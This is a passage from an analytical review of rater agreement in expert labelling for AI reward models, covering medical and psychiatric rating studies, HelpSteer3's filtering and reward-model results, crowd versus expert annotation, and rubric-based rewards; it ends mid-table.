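### Agreement on other medical tasks

Physicians' agreement depends heavily on what they have to decide, and two more studies from 2026 show the range. In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to insert errors into sound step-by-step medical reasoning, for example by replacing a medical fact or deleting a safety check. Physicians at Chinese hospitals then marked which steps were wrong.

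*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) studied value judgments instead. The researchers gave 25 physicians 50 dilemmas, each with two defensible recommendations. One dilemma is whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily or let the patient leave.

| What the physicians judged | Physicians per item | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
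| Whether an answer met a HealthBench criterion | Usually 2 | about 78% | about 0.37 |
| The same, in the Japanese version | 2 | 75.6% | 0.51 |
| Whether a German answer was correct | 10 | 84.1% | 0.61 |
| Whether a reasoning step was wrong | 2 | 84.7% | 0.69 |
| Which of two defensible recommendations to make | 25 | about 62% | 0.24 |

(The kappa for HealthBench is the estimate from above. The 62% is also an estimate, which assumes that physicians picked each option about equally often overall.)

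Part of the difference comes from chance agreement, which was only about 50% for the Japanese physicians because their verdicts were close to evenly balanced. Their kappa is therefore higher than that of HealthBench's physicians, even though they agreed slightly less often.

The rest comes from the tasks. The German physicians judged answers to exam-style questions with a reference answer on the screen, which supplied much of the knowledge a rater might lack. They could also decline to judge an answer, and the agreement figures exclude those cases. When the same physicians rated how hard each question was, without a reference, their agreement was much lower, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.208. The physicians and the questions were the same, so the drop must come from what they had to judge.

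The reasoning study used deliberately inserted errors, so most steps had a correct label. Errors that models make unprompted may be harder to spot, so the 0.69 is probably higher than physicians would achieve on them. Zheng and colleagues also kept a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, which removed 1,600 of 14,982 candidates. This rule may have caught some careless corrections, but it also discards the errors that physicians can detect and models can't.

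Even so, theirs is the only one of these studies to test directly whether physicians' work improves a reward model. Zheng and colleagues trained a model that scores each reasoning step, once with the physicians' review of the training data and once without it. With the review, the share of wrong steps the model caught rose by 6.55 percentage points, and its false alarm rate on sound reasoning chains fell from 5.6% to 2.1%. The test data had gone through the same review, so some of the gain may reflect patterns particular to that process.

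Chandak and colleagues, by contrast, were looking for disagreement. Their reviewers rejected 60 of 110 candidate dilemmas, and in 24 of the final 50, neither option drew more than 70% of the physicians' votes. Much of this disagreement seems to reflect stable differences between physicians rather than noise. Across the 50 dilemmas, 11 of the 25 physicians showed a statistically significant tendency to put some values, such as patient autonomy or avoiding harm, ahead of others. If they had chosen at random, only about one in twenty would have shown such a tendency. The language models in the study were asked about each dilemma ten times and typically gave the same recommendation nearly every time, even when the physicians were divided. A model that graded this consistently would produce very stable verdicts, but where physicians disagree, each verdict would reflect the view of only part of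 the profession.

The low agreement on these dilemmas seems to conflict with the HealthBench finding that real medical uncertainty doesn't increase disagreement. The most likely explanation is that whoever writes the rubric settles such questions before grading starts. If a criterion reads "recommends an involuntary hold, +8", two physicians who disagree about the hold can still agree that an answer meets the criterion. High agreement among the graders therefore doesn't show whether other physicians would have written the same criterion or given it the same points.

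## Three psychiatrists rating mental health answers

Broad scales, such as "empathy" from 1 to 5, leave more to the rater's judgment than HealthBench's specific criteria do. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists score chatbot answers on such scales. The psychiatrists agreed so little that the researchers doubt whether averaged expert scores are a sound standard for training a model.

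The researchers wrote prompts from imaginary users, covering ten risks, such as supporting suicidal thoughts, colluding with delusions and punishing behaviour typical of ADHD, at three levels of severity and three of directness. In an indirect prompt about drinking, for example, the user hints that an after-work routine has grown and that mornings are hard, while in the most direct version the user describes drinking far more than before. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 prompts, which gave 360 answers.

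In a 90-minute calibration session, the psychiatrists went through the scales, scored practice answers and discussed their differences. Each then scored all 360 answers on eight factors, working alone and without knowing which model had written each answer. Afterwards the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes.

### Agreement on the eight factors

The table gives each psychiatrist's average score and the reliability of a single rater's scores. Reliability is measured with a form of intraclass correlation that counts a consistently stricter rater as disagreeing with the others. By a common guideline, values below 0.40 are poor.

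| Factor | Single-rater reliability | A's average | B's average | C's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
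| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Psychiatrists have shown low agreement before. Jafari and colleagues point out that field trials of DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, found kappas between 0.20 and 0.78 depending on the diagnosis. Clinicians in those trials could examine the patient, whereas these three psychiatrists had only a prompt and an answer. The three also differed in their average scores, unlike HealthBench's physicians, who differed little in overall strictness. Psychiatrist A gave higher scores than psychiatrist C in 52% of comparisons and lower scores in 15%.

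The psychiatrists disagreed more on some subjects than on others. The researchers measured how far each answer's three scores lay from their average. Scores of 4, 4 and 2, for instance, lie on average 0.89 points from their mean of 3.33. The typical distance was 0.598 on suicidal thoughts, 0.566 on self-harm and 0.461 on ADHD. Jafari and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists tolerate different amounts of risk and disagree about how directive an answer should be in a crisis.

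The psychiatrists disagreed more about suicide answers than ADHD answers, but only by about a seventh of a point (95% interval 0.024 to 0.256). ADHD had the least disagreement of the ten risks, so comparing suicide with any other risk would give a smaller gap. Hallucinations, at 0.602, produced slightly more disagreement than suicide, although the paper's abstract puts suicide and self-harm above every other category. Still, seven of the ten most contested answers were about suicide or self-harm.

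### The boundaries scale

The psychiatrists disagreed most about boundaries, meaning how clearly an answer states the model's limits and advises professional help when needed. C gave 332 of the 360 answers (92%) a score of 2, while A gave scores of 3, 4 and 5. C explained in the interview that an answer earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI, not a professional. A was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

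Krippendorff's alpha for this factor is −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues describe as disagreement worse than chance. Alpha can be negative because raters use different parts of the scale, even if they don't rank the answers in opposite orders. If A always gave 4 and C always gave 2, their scores for the same answer would never match, but two scores drawn at random from all their scores would match half the time, so alpha would be negative.

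The scale made this split likely. Level 2 is "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and level 4 is "Clear role statement; recommends professional care when warranted". An answer that sends the user to a doctor, makes no diagnosis and doesn't mention that it comes from an AI fits half of each description, so C can defend a 2 and A can defend a 4.

The psychiatrists would probably have agreed much more if they had been asked about the reminder and the referral in separate questions. They would still disagree about how much a missing reminder matters, which is a professional disagreement that rewording can't remove.

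### Three clinical outlooks

The researchers attributed the scores to three outlooks. Psychiatrist A put safety first and asked "could this hurt someone?" about every answer. A generally passed answers that avoided active harm, even if they could have helped more. A's overall average, 4.19, was the highest.

Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the user would seek help. To B, a safe answer could still fail if it was so cold that the user closed the chat. B's scores averaged 3.76 overall. B's empathy and boundary scores had a correlation of 0.90, so B may have been scoring a general impression of each answer.

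C stressed culture and circumstances. Because a model doesn't know how isolated users are or whom they can turn to, C concluded that it should be explicit about its limits. C's ratings had the lowest overall average, 3.64.

The scores fit these outlooks less neatly than Jafari and colleagues suggest, because they describe the harm scales inconsistently. In the results, they treat higher harm scores as meaning more harm, and conclude that C found the answers both more dangerous and less helpful. But their rubric, which the psychiatrists had on screen, defines 5 as no foreseeable harm and 1 as likely death or irreversible harm. Treating higher scores as more harm is also implausible because every average is close to 4 or above, which would mean that all three psychiatrists thought a typical answer from these models was seriously harmful.

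C saw the least harm, B saw the most, and the safety-first psychiatrist was in between when the scale is read in the correct direction. C's overall average is low because of two factors, boundaries and empathy. On the other six, C averaged 4.01, higher than B's 3.82.

The account of C's boundary scores is therefore much better supported than the broader portraits. C stated a rule, and the scores look like the result of applying it. Anyone could check this in the released data by seeing whether the 28 answers that C didn't score 2 contain the reminder. The broader portraits rely on one person per outlook and on interviews held after the scoring, when people may tidy up their reasons. Nobody scored the same answer twice, so unstable opinions could explain some of the disagreement on other factors.

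### What averaging does

An answer might refer the user to a doctor without mentioning that it comes from an AI. If A gives it a 4 and C gives it a 2, the average is 3, which the rubric defines as an answer that has a partial disclaimer but is still slightly too directive. This answer has no disclaimer and isn't directive, so the 3 describes it wrongly and matches neither psychiatrist's view.

Training on the average doesn't produce a compromise either. Suppose adding a reminder leaves A's score at 4 and raises C's from 2 to 4. Their average rises from 3 to 4, so a policy trained on it learns to add the reminder every time, as C's standard requires. Now suppose B dislikes the reminder and lowers a 4 to a 3. The average of all three still rises, from 3.33 to 3.67. But if the psychiatrists voted between the two versions, A would be indifferent and B's and C's votes would cancel out. Whether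 the policy adds reminders therefore depends on how the developer combines the judgments, which Jafari and colleagues rightly call a policy choice.

More raters would make the average more stable, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of the effect. If one rater has reliability $r$, the average of $k$ raters has reliability

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

Pooled over all eight factors, $r$ is 0.269, so differences between the items account for 0.269 of the variance and everything else accounts for 0.731. Averaging three raters' scores leaves the first part unchanged and divides the second by three, to 0.244. The reliability becomes $0.269/(0.269+0.244)$, or 0.525. The guideline counts reliability above 0.75 as excellent, which would take nine raters (0.768), since eight would reach only 0.746.

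Boundaries alone would need 32 raters. The pooled figure also makes the ratings look somewhat more reliable than they are, because it seems to count differences between factors as well as between answers. For example, all three psychiatrists scored relevance above boundaries. The eight separate reliabilities average only 0.21, which would require 12 raters.

High reliability here means that another panel from the same pool would produce a similar average. If half the pool scores like A and half like C, the average will be about 3. If the developer recruits people trained like C, it will be about 2 and look just as stable. The developer can't tell from either average whether an answer should include the reminder.

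### How far the result extends

The study is only an existence proof, which is how Jafari and colleagues present it. All three psychiatrists trained in the United States. The prompts were synthetic single messages, so the psychiatrists had to imagine the person behind each one, and B remarked that colleagues might imagine someone different. Most of the answers were good, which by itself lowers an intraclass correlation.

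The researchers doubt that longer calibration would have helped, since it might only have taught the psychiatrists to conform. Their worry is reasonable, but they didn't test it with a second round.

They also trained no reward model, and these scores don't translate directly into preference labels. A rater who is always stricter is equally strict with both answers in a comparison, so the strictness doesn't change which answer they prefer. For boundaries, differences between the psychiatrists' average scores account for roughly two-thirds of the variance. Removing those differences would raise the reliability from 0.087 to about 0.3, which is still poor, assuming that B's scores varied about as much as the others'. C gave both answers a 2 for boundaries in about 85% of possible pairs, so C's boundary scores would favour neither answer in most comparisons.

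In other studies of clinicians, agreement ranged from almost as poor to good.

- Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, collected 488 ratings from 27 clinicians of how concerning a chatbot's behaviour was. The reliability of a single rater was 0.31, slightly higher than on any of the eight factors but still below 0.40, so poor agreement isn't peculiar to the three psychiatrists.
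- Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025), in *Between Help and Harm*, gave two experts separate criteria for each kind of crisis. Their scores were within one point of each other on 95.3% of answers.
- Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations for safety, with three clinicians on each. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77.

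The 95.3% overstates how closely the two experts agreed. One scored higher than the other on 33.2% of answers and lower on only 6.8%, a more lopsided split than the one between A and C. Scores are also likely to fall within a point of each other when most answers are rated near the top of the scale, as they were in the main part of that study.

The alpha of 0.77 is a counterexample. Bentley and colleagues replaced broad scales with a form of 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts. They trained the clinicians beforehand, then checked agreement after every 30 conversations and gave feedback. So clinicians can judge suicide-related answers consistently if the form lists what to look for.

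But all six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, and may already have shared an outlook. The rubric also settles the question that divided A and C by classifying failure to disclose that the chatbot is an AI as suboptimal but unlikely to cause harm. A clinician with C's views would have to apply that rule, so the ratings would not show the disagreement.

### Alternatives to averaging

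A developer can train a separate reward model for each standard and combine their scores with weights chosen in the open. Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, did this for qualities such as empathy, safety and respect for the patient's autonomy. With equal weights on two of them, the combined reward is

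$$R = 0.5\,r_{\text{empathy}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{safety}}$$

If one answer scores 2 points higher on empathy but 3 points lower on safety, it trails by half a point overall, and training favours the safer answer. In comparisons among seven models, a policy trained on empathy alone won 93.6% of the time on empathy and 47.8% on safety. A policy trained on both won 77.6% of the time on empathy and 62.6% on safety. The developer can see how much empathy the policy loses for the extra safety, and can change how much each score counts.

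Beikzadeh and colleagues got their labels from GPT-5 rather than from clinicians. They surveyed 335 people with recent experience of mental illness, then had GPT-5 play patients based on 150 of them and rank the answers. Six clinicians took part only in the final evaluation, where they compared a policy trained on six qualities with the original model on 100 questions. By majority vote, they preferred the trained policy on at least 64 questions and the original on about 27.

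Yet their agreement on individual questions was very low. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.184 on safety and 0.048 on overall preference. The clinicians leaned the same way overall, but one clinician's vote on a question was almost no help in predicting another's. A reward model trained on such votes might learn that tendency, but it would learn little about which answers are exceptions. The study therefore supports the technique of using separate reward models, but it doesn't show that conflicting clinical judgments make good training data.

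Using a separate reward model for each clinical outlook would also require several raters per outlook, because a model trained on one rater would learn that person's habits. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking raters to state their outlook before they begin, so that developers can separate the groups. A crisis hotline could then give more weight to the outlook that suits its callers. Choosing the weights is harder for a general chatbot because its next user could be in danger or just curious.

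Another approach is to predict the spread of scores for each answer as well as the average, as Zhang and colleagues did. A cautious developer could then prefer an answer that every rater scores 3 to one that some score 4 and others 2, because the first answer's lowest score is higher. The developer could also send the contested answer to a person for review. Both options depend on predicting disagreement from the text, which worked only slightly better than guessing for HealthBench's physicians. Disagreement about boundaries should be easier to predict, since a program can check whether an answer includes a reminder.

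A developer can also choose one standard, write it into the rubric and say who chose it. This is the simplest option, and Bentley and colleagues show that raters can apply such a standard consistently. But it gives a lot of power to whoever writes the rubric. Jafari and colleagues note that strict boundaries may reduce overreliance on chatbots but may drive away people who have no other support, and that patients and carers might weigh those harms differently from psychiatrists.

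They call the conflict over boundaries irreducible, which seems too strong. B's worry that a cold answer makes people leave and the idea that reminders protect isolated users are both predictions. A trial could test them by comparing conversations with and without reminders and counting how many people leave and how many seek care. The results might bring A and C closer together, though they would still have to decide how many people leaving the chat they would accept for each person who gets care.

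## HelpSteer3: specialist raters for reward models

Most of the studies of physicians and psychiatrists measured how much specialists agree but did not train a model on their judgments. In March 2025, NVIDIA released a public dataset of 40,476 comparisons, more than half of them made by raters with specialist skills. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company collected the labels and how well reward models trained on different parts of the data performed.

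NVIDIA wanted specialists because its earlier raters couldn't judge some subjects. For its previous dataset, *HelpSteer2*, Scale AI recruited about 1,000 English speakers in the United States. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) removed prompts that contained code or were in other languages, because these raters lacked the skills to judge them. This is the opposite of Google's instruction to Gemini's raters. Removing the prompts avoids uninformed guesses but leaves whole kinds of task out of the reward model's training.

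### Four pools of raters

| Subset | Comparisons | Entry requirement | Recruiter | Source of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | No special requirement | Scale AI | WildChat |
| STEM (science, technology, engineering, mathematics) | 4,918 | Degree in a relevant subject | Scale AI | WildChat |
| Code | 8,857 | Work experience in software engineering | Scale AI | ShareGPT |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | Fluency in the language | Translated | ShareGPT |

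WildChat and ShareGPT are collections of real conversations with ChatGPT. NVIDIA relied on the two recruiters to find and manage more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Scale AI has had quality problems with expert data in other projects.

Three to five raters independently judged each comparison. They saw two answers from different models and chose one as slightly better, better or much better. This gives a score from −3 to 3, with no zero because raters couldn't call a tie, though they could say that neither answer was valid. They could search the web to check facts but were not allowed to use a language model. According to *HelpSteer* (2023), earlier raters took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample answers.

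Under the guidelines, General and STEM raters skipped tasks that required writing or understanding more than trivial code. All raters skipped requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so the dataset can't show whether specialists would improve a reward model in those fields.

Each rater also wrote a reason of 10 to 50 words, which gives some idea of what decided the choice. Words related to correctness appear in 62.4% of the STEM reasons and 49.4% of the general ones. But reasons may not make good training data. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write a rater's reason before naming the better answer. It picked the right answer on 88.1% of RewardBench, an older test of reward models. A version that only named the better answer reached 90.0%, and an ordinary reward model trained on the raters' scores reached 92.7%.

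### How filtering produces a kappa of 0.89

The reported agreement in HelpSteer3 is very high, with a weighted kappa of 0.890 overall and between 0.857 and 0.897 in the four subsets. (The weighting makes wide disagreements count more.) But NVIDIA calculated it after these steps:

1. It removed every comparison that any rater had marked as having no valid answer.
2. It kept the three scores closest to one another and discarded any others.
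3. It removed the comparison if those three scores still spanned more than two points.
4. It averaged the three scores and rounded the result to the nearest whole number.

If the result is zero, the comparison stays in the published dataset, but NVIDIA doesn't train reward models on it.

If four raters give scores of −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three are −1, 2 and 3. These span four points, which is too wide, so the filter discards the comparison. If four programmers instead give −3, 1, 2 and 3, three prefer the second answer, but the fourth strongly prefers the first because the second answer's code would delete a user's files. The filter drops the −3 and records a preference of 2 for the second answer, whereas the average of all four scores is 0.75. Dropping the outlying score helps if that rater clicked the wrong button, but does harm if that rater was the only one to notice an error.

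HelpSteer2 went through similar filtering, and NVIDIA published its agreement at several stages.

| HelpSteer2 data | Stage | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | Initial collection | 0.465 |
| | After clearer guidelines, quality checks and keeping the closest three scores | 0.706 |
| | After removing items with wide disagreement | 0.791 |
| Preferences | All scores | 0.489 |
| | Closest three scores, without wide disagreement | 0.843 |
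| | Without comparisons that average to zero | 0.878 |

The filter removed about 10% of the preference comparisons because raters disagreed widely, then 22% of the rest because their ratings averaged to zero. The kappa of 0.878 therefore describes only about 70% of the comparisons. For the helpfulness scores, Wang and colleagues estimate that they and Scale AI discarded about half of all ratings. Some of the improvement in agreement on these scores is probably real, because the team clarified how the guidelines applied to unusual cases, but Scale AI also removed raters who often disagreed with others. When Zhang and colleagues restored the discarded ratings and compared raters on the difference between their helpfulness scores for the two answers, kappa was 0.389.

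A simple calculation shows that the filter alone can produce high agreement. If three raters chose among the six scores at random, about 28% of comparisons would pass the filter, and the weighted kappa among them would be 0.83, or 0.86 without the comparisons whose scores average to zero. A kappa of 0.89 after filtering is therefore not much higher than guessing would produce.

The share of comparisons removed is more informative. The filter would remove 72% of comparisons if each had three random scores. It removed only about 10% in HelpSteer2, where most items had three raters, so those raters clearly weren't guessing. With five scores, the filter can't remove any comparison for wide disagreement, because at least three raters must favour the same answer, and any three scores on the same side of zero are within two points of each other.

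Even the two filtered datasets are hard to compare. Wang and colleagues compare HelpSteer3's kappa of 0.890 with HelpSteer2's 0.878, but the HelpSteer3 figure appears to include comparisons whose scores average to zero, while the HelpSteer2 figure excludes them. Including them lowers HelpSteer2's kappa to 0.843. Kappa also depends on how strong the preferences are. The multilingual subset has the lowest kappa, but its scores cluster more around zero. Judging by the published spread of preferences, the average squared difference between two raters' scores is about 0.83 in that subset and 0.87 in the general one, so the multilingual raters don't seem to have disagreed more than the general ones.

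Other fields have the same problem. *Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering* (2026) reports Krippendorff's alpha for all texts, including difficult ones, and notes that an earlier study reached kappas of 0.48 to 0.86 after dropping sentences on which most raters didn't agree. Filtering before training can be sensible, but agreement calculated afterwards shows how well raters agree on the remaining data, not on the task as a whole.

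### Scores of the reward models

NVIDIA trained its reward models from Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. It multiplied the usual Bradley-Terry loss for each comparison by 1 for a slight preference, 2 for a clear one and 3 for a strong one. In the example of the four programmers, discarding the fourth score raises the rounded preference from 1 to 2, which doubles the weight of the label.

Wang and colleagues tested the reward models on two benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. In both, the model scores a better and a worse answer to the same prompt and is correct if the better answer scores higher, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. RM-Bench covers chat, mathematics, code and safety. The worse answer is longer or more elaborately formatted on its hard items, while the better answer is on its easy items. JudgeBench covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

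| Training data | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard items | RM-Bench, code | JudgeBench | JudgeBench, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, STEM and Code | 79.9 | 71.1 | 69.3 | 73.7 | 66.7 |
| Multilingual only | 82.4 | 80.0 | 66.8 | 69.4 | 59.5 |
| All four subsets | 78.5 | 71.9 | 66.1 | 68.9 | 71.4 |
| General only | 77.1 | 67.5 | 63.1 | 69.7 | 59.5 |
| STEM only | 78.4 | 70.1 | 68.5 | 68.9 | 66.7 |
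| Code only | 73.5 | 52.2 | 65.5 | 72.0 | 54.8 |
| HelpSteer2's preferences | 77.3 | 64.5 | 63.7 | 68.6 | 54.8 |

The two headline scores, 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, come from different models. Training on all four subsets gave lower overall scores than either of those models achieved, so adding specialist data didn't always help.

The researchers describe the results as an improvement of about ten points over the best previously reported reward models, which had scored 70.1% on RM-Bench and 64.3% on JudgeBench. Training the same starting model on the older HelpSteer2 preferences already gives 77.3% and 68.6%, so 7.2 of the 12.3 points gained on RM-Bench and 4.3 of the 9.4 gained on JudgeBench don't come from the new data.

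The multilingual model did best on RM-Bench because answer length influenced it less. When both answers were short, it and the English model (trained on the other three subsets) each chose the right one about 85% of the time. When the wrong answer was longer, accuracy fell to 59.8% for the English model but only to 78.3% for the multilingual model. The English model did better on easy items, where favoring longer answers helps, scoring 92.1% to the multilingual model's 86.5%.

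### Code ratings and code tests

The model trained only on code ratings did poorly on code. It got 54.8% of JudgeBench's coding items right, barely better than guessing. On RM-Bench's code items it scored 65.5%, while the STEM model scored 68.5% even though STEM raters had skipped tasks that involved code.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the raters judged code by different standards from those used in the benchmarks. The benchmarks measure only correctness, and many of the correct programs have few comments. NVIDIA told its code raters to consider correctness, but also whether the code had enough comments and followed an established style, which are reasonable demands for code that other people will maintain. If two programs both work, a rater following the guidelines will prefer the one with clear comments. A reward model trained on many such pairs may then give too much weight to comments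 when only one program works.

The other results fit this explanation. The code model scored highest of any model on RM-Bench's easy items, at 94.0%, but only 52.2% on the hard ones, so it relied heavily on length and formatting. Code raters also mentioned length or detail in 38.0% of their reasons, compared with 31.3% for general raters. The explanation is still a hypothesis. A direct test would have the same programmers rate the same code with and without the instruction about style.

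The weak JudgeBench coding result is also based on very few items. All the published coding scores are multiples of 1/42, which suggests that there are only 42 coding items. If so, the code model got only two fewer right than the general model. On JudgeBench as a whole, the code model scored 72.0%, higher than any other model trained on a single subset, so its raters had apparently taught it something about correctness.

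### Whether expertise explains the gains

The subsets differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of expertise. Compared with the general subset, the multilingual one has a different recruiter, older prompts, shorter answers, weaker preferences and less than half as many comparisons. The reward model trained on it has the best RM-Bench score, although the subset's raters qualified through language fluency rather than subject knowledge.

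STEM and General are easier to compare. Scale AI recruited both pools, the prompts came from the same collection, and the raters lived in similar places (58.9% and 57.3% in the United States). The STEM model was trained on about a quarter as many comparisons, but it did slightly better on RM-Bench and slightly worse on JudgeBench. One specialist label may improve a reward model as much as several ordinary ones. It's also possible that a reward model learns more about correctness from science questions, whoever rates them, or that the extra general comparisons added little after the first 5,000. NVIDIA also tried three learning rates for each model and evaluated it at several points in training, so differences of a point or so may be due to chance.

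Wang and colleagues then trained policies from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct against three reward models. The third reward model in the table, from 2024, was trained on HelpSteer2 data without the specialist pools.

| Reward model | Its RM-Bench score | Policy on MT Bench (out of 10) | Policy on Arena Hard | Policy on WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | 8.29 | 62.4 | 52.5 |
| English | 79.9 | 9.24 | 87.0 | 60.0 |
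| Multilingual | 82.4 | 8.81 | 69.8 | 55.5 |
| NVIDIA's 2024 reward model | 70.7 | 9.04 | 80.7 | 58.9 |

The English reward model produced the best policy on all three tests. The older reward model achieved about three-quarters of that gain on Arena Hard, so most of that improvement didn't require the new specialists. The multilingual model had the highest RM-Bench score but produced the weakest of the three trained policies.

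One possible reason is that language models grade the answers on these three tests, and such graders often favour long, well-formatted answers. Training against a reward model that also favours long answers would then raise a policy's test score more than training against one that doesn't. Another possible reason is that the policies trained on different prompts. Each used the prompts from its own reward model's training data, so the multilingual policy trained on multilingual prompts. A human evaluation of the three policies could help separate these explanations.

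### Crowds and experts labelling the same medical text

Isolating the value of expertise requires giving experts and non-experts the same material to label. Two older studies did this with medical abstracts. They used the labels to train small information-extraction programs rather than reward models, so their results are better evidence about the labels than about today's systems.

In *Crowdsourcing Ground Truth for Medical Relation Extraction*, Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty (2016) collected judgments on whether each of 975 sentences said that one of two highlighted medical terms caused or treated the other. One medical student judged each sentence for $2.00, and 15 crowd workers judged it for $0.66 in total. The researchers trained a classifier on each set of labels and measured its accuracy with the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses.

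| Training labels | F1 for "causes" | F1 for "treats" |
|---|---|---|
| 15 crowd workers combined | 0.642 | 0.854 |
| One medical student | 0.638 | 0.832 |
| One crowd worker | 0.483 | 0.811 |

The combined crowd matched the medical students, while labels from a single crowd worker gave the worst results. The labels became stable at about ten workers per sentence. The comparison isn't quite even, because the crowd had 15 opinions on each sentence and the experts had one. Dumitrache and colleagues acknowledge that several experts per sentence would have been better.

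The two groups also made different mistakes. Medical students sometimes marked a relation they knew to be true but the sentence didn't state. One sentence mentioned "the relation between" haemophilia and a joint disease it causes, and the students marked it as saying that one caused the other. Crowd workers were more likely to notice the word "treatments" and miss that it didn't connect the two highlighted terms. With 15 workers, such slips tended to cancel out, but shared gaps in medical knowledge would not.

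Experts did better in the second study. In *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance*, Yang, Tar and colleagues (2019) started with about 5,000 abstracts of clinical trials in which crowd workers had marked the words describing each treatment. They trained a model to predict which sentences crowd workers would get wrong, then paid people with advanced medical training to mark the 1,000 abstracts with the most difficult sentences and another 1,000 chosen at random.

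On the random abstracts, a program trained on expert labels had an F1 score of 67.0 out of 100, compared with 60.5 for one trained on crowd labels. The gap was wider on the difficult abstracts, where the scores were 66.7 and 58.5. Training on crowd labels for all 5,000 abstracts gave a score of 65.3, still lower than training on expert labels for 1,000. Medical experts had also labelled the test data, which may have favoured programs trained on labels from similar people.

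Crowd workers mainly erred by missing words they should have marked. On the difficult abstracts, 84% of the words marked by the program trained on crowd labels were correct, but it found only 45% of the words it should have marked. When the program was trained on expert labels, 68% of the words it marked were correct, and it found 65% of those it should have marked. Yang and colleagues suspect that crowd workers didn't know enough medicine to recognise some treatments.

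The two results may differ because Dumitrache and colleagues highlighted the terms for their raters, while the crowd workers in the later study had to find the relevant words themselves. Yang and colleagues also point out that their experts already held advanced medical degrees.

Combining the two groups was the best use of a limited budget. The program scored 70.3 when experts labeled the 1,000 difficult abstracts and crowd workers labeled the rest, and 68.3 when experts labeled the random abstracts instead. Having experts label both sets raised the score only to 70.6. A developer of reward models could likewise send specialists the comparisons that lay raters are likely to get wrong. It would first need to predict which ones those are, and predicting where HealthBench's physicians would disagree proved very difficult.

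### Clearer instructions for experts

Experts with the right knowledge can still disagree because they apply different standards. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) ran into this at Meta while building *Multimodal RewardBench*, a test for reward models that judge answers about images. They hired experts in mathematics and 30 academic subjects, and raters for general questions, through the data company Surge AI at $250 an hour. Three people judged each item that needed human labels.

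In pilot rounds, some raters marked answers down over details that nobody could settle, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor in a picture was water or oil. The researchers then told raters to look for major errors, including major omissions and clear mistakes in reasoning. The share of answers on which all three raters agreed about correctness rose from 61% to 75%. Agreement between two raters therefore rose from 74% to about 83%, because two of the three still agree when the verdict isn't unanimous. For choices between two answers, the researchers' measure of agreement rose from 63% to 75%.

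The new instructions didn't necessarily make the verdicts more accurate, because they excluded some questions, and a rater who was right about a small error now had to ignore it. They make sense for a developer who cares mainly about serious mistakes, and changing instructions costs much less than hiring more experts. However, the developer would need to add that a small numerical error in a drug dose can be a major one.

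Experts also found faults in answers that a program checking only the final result would have rewarded. For the mathematics and academic questions, the researchers selected answers that ended with the correct result and asked experts to check the reasoning. They discarded about 40% of these answers because the experts found flaws in the steps.

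## Expert-written rubrics as training rewards

The experts who checked reasoning for Multimodal RewardBench judged existing answers, so their verdicts don't cover new kinds of mistakes that a policy makes later. An expert can instead write a rubric that lists what a good answer to a prompt must contain, and a model can check every new answer against it. HealthBench tests models this way, and other researchers have used the same kind of rubric as a training reward.

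### The training loop

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models in a loop with five steps:

1. A domain expert or a language model writes criteria for a prompt and marks how important each one is.
2. The policy writes several answers to the prompt, 16 in this case.
3. A grader, which is another language model, decides which criteria each answer meets.
4. The grades become one reward per answer, usually the points earned divided by the points available.
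5. A reinforcement learning algorithm makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The algorithm here is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with the others written for the same prompt:

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

$R_j$ is the reward of answer $j$, and $A_j$ sets the direction and strength of the push on it.

One of the medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer advises about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. Suppose the rubric had only three criteria: applying the formula (1.0 point), recommending about 150 mEq (1.0) and explaining why the first dose is only partial (0.7). Four sampled answers might then fare like this:

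| Answer | Reward | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula, recommends 150 mEq and explains why | 1.00 | +1.37 |
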